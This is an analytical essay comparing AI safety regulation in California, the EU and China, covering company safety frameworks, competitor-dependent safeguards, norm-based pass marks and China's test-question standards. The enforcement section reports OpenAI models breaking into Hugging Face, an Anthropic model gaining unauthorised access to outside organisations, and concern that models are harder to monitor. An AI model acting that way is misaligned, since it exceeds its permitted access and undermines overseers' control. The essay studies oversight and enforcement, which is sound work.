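Anthropic and OpenAI had safety frameworks before these laws existed, and each has since written another document to comply with them. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, considers it much weaker than the company's main plan. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the compliance framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In the main plan, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and leaves SB 53's definitions to "separate compliance frameworks".

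In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its own legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The company's older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The new document lists the influences on OpenAI's approach to risk, including ISO 42001 (an international standard for managing AI), NIST guidance, frontier safety laws and "industry best practices". This is rather circular, because California's law refers companies to industry practice and OpenAI's document refers back to the law.

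When a company has two plans, it is less clear which promises a state can enforce. The penalty for breaking a framework most obviously applies to the document the company publishes for the regulator. An Attorney General could argue that the voluntary plan also counts as a framework, because SB 53 defines the term broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The ban on misleading statements probably also covers what a company tells the public about its voluntary plan.

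### Safeguards that depend on competitors

The voluntary plans of all three leading American developers have tied some safeguards to what other companies do. Under a clause added in April 2025, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

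Google DeepMind similarly warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole field applies them.

Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. The current plan separates what Anthropic expects to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to the second list unilaterally. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has three commitments that depend on competitors:

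- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and will delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

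A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research is dramatically speeding up AI progress.

OpenAI's clause allows it to weaken safeguards when a competitor is careless, while Anthropic's commitments require more of it when competitors are careful or far behind. But Anthropic's three commitments do not cover the most worrying case, a close race against careless competitors, where the company promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace, and the developer that stopped loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument for binding every developer to the same rule, but a weaker one for letting each company decide when its competitors' behaviour frees it from its promises.

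### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the requirements of its Preparedness Framework.

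OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but admitted that it had no robust way to measure the ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the framework and concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

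SB 53 was already in force. If the Preparedness Framework counted as OpenAI's framework under the law at the time, breaking it could have cost the company up to $1 million. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged that it had complied. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model's release, and mentions no action by California's Attorney General.

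Even a precise safety limit does not constrain a company that also chooses when to apply it. In August 2025, the developer xAI published a framework that barred it from releasing any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that benchmark. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

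### How norm-based grading works: an invented example

On a strict reading, SB 53 holds a company to its own plan, not to what other companies do. But an auditor deciding whether a company kept a vague promise, such as "robust safeguards", may have little to judge by except other developers' practices. Outside evaluators working inside AI companies have the same difficulty.

Suppose an inspector runs the same 100 test attacks against five developers' models and counts how many get past each model's safeguards. In the first year, the invented counts are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The inspector could pass every company that does at least as well as the median (the middle result), or could set a fixed limit of 5. In the second year, every count doubles.

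| Developer | Year 1: attacks let through | Median (6) | Fixed limit (5) | Year 2: attacks let through | Median (12) | Fixed limit (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Pass | Pass | 4 | Pass | Pass |
| B | 4 | Pass | Pass | 8 | Pass | Fail |
| C | 6 | Pass | Fail | 12 | Pass | Fail |
| D | 8 | Fail | Fail | 16 | Fail | Fail |
| E | 10 | Fail | Fail | 20 | Fail | Fail |

Under the median, the same three companies pass in both years. Their certificates would look identical, although twice as many attacks succeed in the second year. Under the fixed limit, two companies pass in the first year and only one in the second.

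The median also creates odd incentives. If C alone gets worse in the first year, going from 6 to 8, the median rises to 8, so C still passes and D now passes too. With only five companies, one decision in the middle of the group can move the pass mark. If A, the best company, stops every attack, the pass mark stays the same and nobody's result changes.

Competitor clauses can push standards down in another way. If A and B both have a clause like OpenAI's, and E releases a dangerous model with its count of 10, B could relax its safeguards until its count is 9, and A could then relax its own until its count is 8. Each would still be more protective than the competitor it pointed to, but A would let through four times as many attacks as before. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might prevent this, but would be less likely to if the company counted only its own model's marginal risk.

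The harm from a successful attack does not depend on how the developer ranks against other companies. An attacker can choose the weakest model, and even the safest of five models may be too dangerous to release. If all five developers tested their safeguards only in English, attacks in other languages might work on every model, yet no company would fall below the norm.

An inspector with no numerical threshold to apply also has weak grounds for failing a company. The company can reply that its competitors do the same thing and nobody has stopped them. The inspector then has to show that the whole industry is careless, probably using evidence that the industry controls.

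### The *T.J. Hooper*

American courts dealt with a similar argument in a case about tugboats. In March 1928 two tugs, including the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the captains missed forecasts that would have warned them of the storm in time to shelter.

In 1932 a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable even though most tug companies did not supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must ultimately decide what care requires. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and the owner was not excused because few other companies had bought one.

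Courts have widely followed this principle in negligence cases. An AI developer sued for negligence could therefore cite its competitors' practices as evidence, but matching them would not guarantee a win. SB 53 leaves such claims available, because its duties add to those under other laws. The principle is much less useful to an Attorney General enforcing SB 53 itself, who has to show that a company broke its plan or one of the law's other rules. A company does not break its plan by skipping a precaution it never promised to take.

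### The case for using industry practice

The *T.J. Hooper* also shows why industry practice is useful. One tug company did supply its boats with radios, which helped show that the precaution was practical. In a young field, the companies running the tests often know best which safeguards work, and an official who ignored them might require something useless or impossible. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who considers it a strength that SB 53 is not prescriptive, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

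The doubling in the invented example could also have happened because the inspector switched to harder attacks while the safeguards stayed the same. The median would then give the right result, since no company had become less careful, but the fixed limit would wrongly fail B. A fixed pass mark makes sense only while the test stays comparable, and AI tests change constantly. An inspector can reduce this problem by running the old and new attacks side by side for a while, but that takes time and money.

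A standard based on industry norms can become stricter as companies improve. If every count in the first year were halved, all five companies would meet the fixed limit and have no regulatory reason to improve further. But the median would fall to 3, and D and E would still have to improve to meet it. Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards could also raise standards. The EU's code of practice sets a more demanding target than the median. Its definition of "state of the art", as quoted by METR (2025), "goes beyond best practice", although the code also allows comparison with models already on the market.

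AI companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. California's legislature called this "an industry best practice" when it made frameworks compulsory. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid*, found the same pattern in social media, where companies' voluntary complaint systems later became legal requirements in the EU and India. Voluntary practice was uneven, however. Meta disclosed the training data for its first LLaMA model but not for Llama 2.

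Fixed commitments can also distort a company's judgement when it does its own testing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said its strict thresholds created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, since reaching a threshold could have meant slowing down while competitors continued. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions because of this pressure, but his account suggests that fixed thresholds work better when they apply to every competitor and someone outside the company does the testing.

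These arguments support using industry practice as evidence when choosing a pass mark, but they don't require the pass mark to move with the industry. In the invented example, an inspector could fix the limit at the first year's median of 6. Only A would pass in the second year, and everyone could see that safeguards had got worse. The inspector could lower the limit as safeguards improved, and raise it only after showing that the test had become harder.

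Somebody outside the companies would have to make those decisions, as an independent board does in accounting. SB 53 gives no agency that job. New York's new office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, but the Act mainly concerns publication and reporting, so the office probably could not set a maximum failure rate without new legislation.

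## The European Union's code of practice and unfinished technical standards

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also leaves much of the detail to people outside government. For AI systems in sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the Act sets broad requirements and relies on Europe's technical standards bodies to make them specific. For the most capable general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice describes how a developer can comply, and the developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

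### High-risk systems and the standards bodies

The Act's "high-risk" category covers stand-alone systems in listed fields, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and AI inside products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act does not specify what level is appropriate for a system that sorts job applications.

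The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to fill in such details. Their members are national standards organisations, and a joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. The Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act, according to its *General FAQ*. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so authorities must assume that it meets the matching legal requirements unless they can show otherwise. Companies may ignore the standards, but they must then show compliance another way.

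The Commission originally wanted the standards by the end of April 2025. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, blames the delay on the breadth of the request, a tight timetable, limited resources and the need for consensus in an unusually large committee. The Act also has requirements that existing international work did not cover.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a shortcut that they described as exceptional and temporary. Under it, a draft that does well in its public enquiry (the consultation stage) skips the formal vote that normally follows. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that comments from the enquiry are then held for the standard's next version. The first version may therefore contain faults that commenters had already pointed out.

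At least one standard, EN 18286, is now finished. It covers quality management, meaning the internal procedures a company uses to keep its products within the law. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October. It is unclear whether the Commission has cited the standard. Without a citation, following it does not lead to a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

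Legislators moved the Act's deadlines to give the standards bodies more time. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline. One reason for the change, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to let companies see the standards and guidelines before they have to comply. That is fair to companies, but slow work in a private committee thus helped postpone the legal requirements by up to 16 months.

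### When a company needs a notified body

Once the requirements apply, most stand-alone high-risk systems will need only self-assessment before they go on sale. Some others will need an assessment by a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved to do this work. The developer normally chooses and pays the notified body.

| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale |
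|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring, education and most other listed uses | The developer |
| Biometrics, where the developer fully applies the cited standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| AI inside a regulated product | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body for medical devices |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

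For biometrics, finishing the standards will reduce outside checking, because a developer that follows them can assess itself. This makes sense if the standards are precise enough for an inspector to catch a false claim later. If they mostly require "appropriate" measures, the developer will judge itself against a vague text and still gain a legal presumption that it complies.

National authorities will do most of the checking after sale, and many governments have been slow to prepare. Only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for this work by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

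### Who wrote the code for the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do so.

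Nine people led the drafting of that chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, they describe themselves as independent experts whom the Commission appointed. They published several drafts over about nine months and invited comments from companies, researchers and campaigners.

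In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs were still refining key performance indicators, which measure how well a company has kept a commitment. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators, and the chairs told readers not to expect any in the final version. They had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Removing all the indicators left inspectors with fewer fixed measures to check, although an indicator is not necessarily a pass mark.

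The Code carries less legal weight than a cited standard. Its text states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A developer can also comply with the Act without signing the Code, although most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

### How a company sets its own acceptable risk

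Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method is good enough.

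Suppose a developer's lowest tier for cyberattacks covers models that can find known types of software flaw, and its next tier covers models that can break into a defended company network without human help. The developer might accept the first tier with ordinary monitoring and the second only with much stronger safeguards. Another developer could set the tiers and safeguards differently. The Code requires both to add an "appropriate" safety margin for errors in their tests and for safeguards that fail, but does not specify its size. Developers can give their risk estimates as numbers or as words such as "moderate".

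A signatory may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under its own criteria. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, improve the safeguards and assess the risks again.

Unlike the American state laws, the Code requires the company to justify its criteria to a regulator. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy of the company's safety framework. By the day of release, it normally also gets a report explaining why the company considers the risks acceptable. The report must include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office can check some of the company's reasoning, but the company can launch without the office's approval.

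The public sees much less, because companies publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details.

### What "state of the art" demands

The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models accept as best at the time, so the companies under inspection collectively set the norm they are judged by. The "state of the art" is a more demanding standard, defined as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Under this standard, if every developer used the same weak test while university researchers had a better one, a company could not defend the weak test by pointing to its competitors.

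The higher standard applies to testing a model, estimating its risks and drawing out its full abilities. The commitment on safeguards is looser. It requires them to be "appropriate", which the Code defines to include best practice as well as the state of the art. According to the introduction, companies will often need at least the state of the art unless they can conclusively rule out the risk by simpler means.

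Nobody publishes an official list of state-of-the-art methods. A company must keep a record of why it chose a method and show it to the AI Office on request, so the two may argue about which methods were state of the art on a particular date. The AI Office will probably need its own researchers to win such an argument.

The Code is more exact about security. Signatories must defend against several kinds of attackers, including those roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They must encrypt unreleased model weights in transit and in storage, with at least 256-bit security, and check access permissions at least every six months. Signatories can substitute another measure that achieves the same objective. These requirements suggest that drafters can write fixed standards where a field has mature methods, as cybersecurity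 does for encryption.

Even the security chapter has a moving threshold. A model is exempt from these duties if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Guarding a model's weights has little point when better ones are free, but the exemption covers more models each time somebody releases a stronger open one.

### Outside evaluators and reference models

Signatories must test a new model themselves and also have qualified outside evaluators test it. The company chooses the evaluators, but they must not depend on it financially. It must give them adequate access, time and computing power. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most tests.

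A company can go ahead without an outside evaluator in two cases. In the first, it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. In the second, its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that the Code calls a safe reference model.

A reference model must meet three conditions:

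- It went on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment and the AI Office has received the report.
- The company knows enough about how it works. For another developer's model, this includes access to the weights.
- The company has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then score no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks of dangerous ability, apart from negligible or minor differences. It must also not create a materially different way for harm to happen or have any known feature that would materially increase the risk. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk.

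Suppose a developer released Model A in May 2025 and now wants to launch Model B, which is cheaper and better at programming. The invented scores below show how often each model completes a set of dangerous tasks.

| Risk | Model A | Model B | Can Model B rely on Model A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 40% | 38% | Yes, if it meets the other conditions |
| Loss of control | 25% | 25% | Yes, if it meets the other conditions |
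| Cyberattacks | 30% | 52% | No |
| Manipulation | 60% | 60% | Yes, if it meets the other conditions |

The developer needs an outside evaluator for cyberattacks, but can test for the other three risks itself. It still has to do its own full assessment and explain the comparison to the AI Office. If Model B could use laboratory equipment and Model A could not, Model B would probably need an outside evaluation for weapons too, whatever its score.

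Model A went on sale before the Code existed, so it may never have had an outside evaluation for weapons risk. Model B does not need one if it is no worse than Model A. The rule therefore treats older models as acceptable unless the company has reason to think otherwise.

The comparisons can also form a chain. Once the developer has assessed Model B and submitted its report, Model B can apparently serve as the reference for Model C. If each new model scores one percentage point higher on the weapons test, and the developer treats each increase as minor, the score rises from 38% to 48% after ten models. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors, and the AI Office could object that the small increases had added up. But the rule doesn't require the developer to compare the tenth model with Model A.

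The rule sensibly keeps scarce qualified evaluators from wasting time retesting every smaller or cheaper version of a familiar model. It also gives companies little chance to use a careless competitor as an excuse, because they can rarely see a rival's unpublished weights. Limiting the length of the chain, or requiring that the first model in it has had an outside evaluation, would keep most of these benefits.

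### The AI Office and its contractors

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that would be $15 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in California.

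The Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases the dialogues do not resolve. Companies may speak more openly in private, but outsiders cannot see what the AI Office asked for or accepted.

According to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and the AI Office has also sought contractors for technical help. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* values the tender at €9,080,000, in six lots. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reports that five of the lots cover categories of systemic risk and that bids were due by 25 August 2025. The total is roughly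 a third of the lowest first-year estimate for the federally funded testing centres proposed in the United States, although the EU contractors would support the AI Office's own staff.

In its tender notice "Technical Assistance for AI Safety", the European Commission asked contractors to run workshops with the AI Office that would produce risk scenarios and "corresponding thresholds", and to build testing tools "private to the Commission". The work would be publicly funded, so the contractors would not depend on AI developers for these fees. A contractor that also sold evaluations to AI companies could still have a conflict of interest, so it matters who wins the contracts and who their other clients are.

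The tools need to be private, as any test items do. But if the thresholds stay private too, companies could face a numerical pass mark that nobody outside the Commission can see, even though the public Code contains no such mark.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and asked about safety, security and training.

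The AI Office has scrutinised OpenAI and Anthropic more closely. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In speeches in October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described requests to developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

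In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. No fine or forced withdrawal appears to have followed so far.

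Lawyers disagree with the Commission about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Code does cover development, and requires signatories to isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves elsewhere and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act. If the exemption applies, the AI Office may be unable to punish an escape during testing, even by a model that a company is about to release.

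In November, three nonprofits wrote an open letter to EU leaders, with support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, the nonprofits argued that the Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify those declarations. The AI Office's questions do not yet meet that need, because the companies also supply the answers.

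### Should industry write the detail?

Critics of the technical standards argue that companies can shape the law by sending experts to committees that few outsiders can follow. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, concerns transparency in the standards process and the mix of experts in JTC 21. The AI Standards Hub says that following the committee's progress used to require access to its meetings or piecing together minutes and draft work programmes. Smith, by contrast, describes the committee as one of the largest and most diverse in the history of European standards.

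CEN and CENELEC reply that the enquiry stage is open to all their national members and stakeholders, ensuring "full transparency and inclusiveness". That answer is weaker when a draft can go straight from the enquiry to publication. People without a seat on the committee can object, but companies may be using the standard, with a legal presumption in their favour, before anyone acts on the objection.

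Legislators probably would not have done the technical work better, since any test methods they put in the Act in 2024 would already need amending. The Commission also keeps some control, because it can refuse to cite a standard that does not reflect the law.

The Code has a stronger defence against this criticism, because the Commission chose the people who led the drafting and they published their drafts as they went. Anyone can compare the drafts and see that the drafters removed the performance indicators between the second and the third. The drafts don't show who persuaded them to do so, but they give journalists and legislators a specific decision to ask about. The seven-page American framework has no comparable record.

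The Code's main weakness is that it lets each developer decide how much risk the public should bear, a political choice that legislators could make. The thresholds from the AI Office's contractors could provide an outside check, but if they stay unpublished, the public will not know how much risk the Commission has accepted on its behalf.

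## China's published pass marks for generative AI

China's main standard for generative AI contains numerical pass marks, while the EU's code leaves each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. A model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions, and the Chinese standard lists 31 risks that make an answer unacceptable.

The pass marks first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, published by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard with the same title that took effect on 1 November 2025. Both documents are public, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated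 them into English. The drafters of the 2025 version included universities, state institutes and a research arm of the Ministry of Public Security, along with Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, whose own models have to pass.

*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise on the 2024 draft of the national standard, notes that the standard is only "recommended" and not legally binding. The binding requirements come from rules issued in July 2023, under which anyone who offers the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a safety assessment and a filing with the authorities. Companies use the standard to prepare that assessment.

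### The 31 risks

The standard sorts the risks into five categories. A company writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk, and should update it at least once a month.

| Category | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 | 400 |
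| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, gender, age, health | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 | 100 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 | 140 |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, unhelpful content | 20 | 40 |

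The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. The questions must cover every language the service supports and every kind of output, such as text and images.

The company also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, drawn from at least the first two categories. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A model that refused every question about Chinese politics would do well on the first bank and badly on the second.

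### What a company has to measure

Testing begins with the training data. A company must sample each source before collecting from it and again afterwards, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters the data and tests what is left. The 2025 version sets these pass marks:

| What the company tests | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
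| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks, by hand and by software | At least 1,000 questions for each method | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model must therefore refuse at least 285 of 300 sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 15 of 300 that it should answer.

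These numbers differ in status. The 2025 standard puts the 90% mark and the 5% limit on data sources in its main text. The sizes of the question banks, the refusal marks and the other data tests are in an annex "for reference". In the 2024 version, the bank sizes were recommendations that could not change a company's overall result.

The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter removes or replaces an answer, so the finished service may be safer than its score suggests. Filters seem to do much of the censoring. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that much of the censorship vanished when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers. The raw score matters more when a developer lets anyone download a model, because users can run it without the company's filters.

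### How a service gets its filing number

The 2024 version let a company assess itself or hire an outside agency. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts had to sign a self-assessment. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody hired an agency. A company that did would choose the agency and presumably pay it.

The company then applies to its provincial cyberspace office, a local arm of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. According to the Guangzhou city government's filing guide, the company submits its safety report, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also supplies test accounts with and without its extra moderation filters, so officials can see how the model behaves without them.

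The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company revises the model or the paperwork based on the office's feedback and applies again. If it passes, the national CAC repeats the review and either issues a filing number or makes the company restart the process. An app that only calls a model already on file goes through a simpler registration that doesn't require a safety report.

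Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms now merely register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model. Bit Wise cites both in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* and, after interviewing Chinese lawyers in 2024, concluded that officials can keep a public service offline. That conclusion fits Sheehan's account better, as does the Guangzhou guide, which describes two rounds of official tests before a company gets a number.

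The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes a list of the services that pass. It had 190 entries in August 2024. By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245, plus 955 registered apps, according to the CAC's notice of new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). An app must display the name and number of the model it uses, so users can look up the model.

The register omits failed applicants, so outsiders cannot calculate how many the regulator rejects. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* reports that the register tracks model families rather than individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share one entry although they are quite different models. The standard calls for a new in-house assessment after "important" updates but does not define "important". The system does not cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

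### The officials' own tests

The published marks are only part of what a model has to pass. When Bit Wise was writing, there was no official information about what the CAC tested. The lawyers expected content to be the main concern, and some said the CAC had outsourced the testing to other agencies, which they did not name. Some sources said the provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said they just forwarded the documents.

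The best description of a test comes from a July 2024 Financial Times article, which Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes at length. Officials put batches of questions to each model, many about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of a Hangzhou company said a special CAC team came to the office and did the audit in a conference room. The company failed the first test for reasons that were unclear, and asked its peers what to change. It passed the second time, after a process that took months and "a bit of guessing and adjusting".

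That does not sound like the feedback promised in the Guangzhou guide, though one company's experience in 2024 may not be typical of other provinces or of the system today. The pass marks also seem to vary. NetEase, a technology company that helps others comply, has said that provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard requires. According to Bit Wise, NetEase advises clients to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%.

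China therefore publishes the standard that companies use to assess themselves, but not the one they must meet to get permission to launch. A company can calculate whether it meets the published standard, but it may have to fail the launch standard to find out what that standard requires.

### What 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 show

If a company draws 1,000 questions at random from its bank and judges 900 of the model's answers acceptable, the model scores exactly 90% and passes.

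A different sample would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error of a proportion is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For a score of 90% on 1,000 questions, that is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1/1,000, or about 0.95 percentage points. Statisticians usually allow about twice that on each side, giving a range of roughly 88% to 92%. This range estimates the model's score on the wider set of questions that the bank represents.

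The standard does not allow for this error. A model whose true rate is 89% would pass a single check about one time in six. If it were tested four times with fresh questions, it would have a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once. The standard does not limit how many samples a company may draw. To be reasonably sure that the true rate was at least 90%, an inspector would have to require about 916 acceptable answers.

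A larger sample would reduce this error, but every unacceptable answer would still count the same, whether it contained an insult about somebody's home region or instructions that could get somebody killed. The score also pools all 31 risks. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a company may have only 20 about endangering people's health, and a sample of 1,000 would include about 10 of them. A model that answered all 10 dangerously would lose one percentage point. A model could also fail every question on four of the "socialist core values" risks, at about 25 questions each, and still score 90% if the rest of its answers were acceptable.

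England's food hygiene scheme avoids this problem by limiting a café's worst single score as well as its total. The Chinese standard could do the same by setting separate pass marks, although 10 questions would be far too few to measure each risk reliably.

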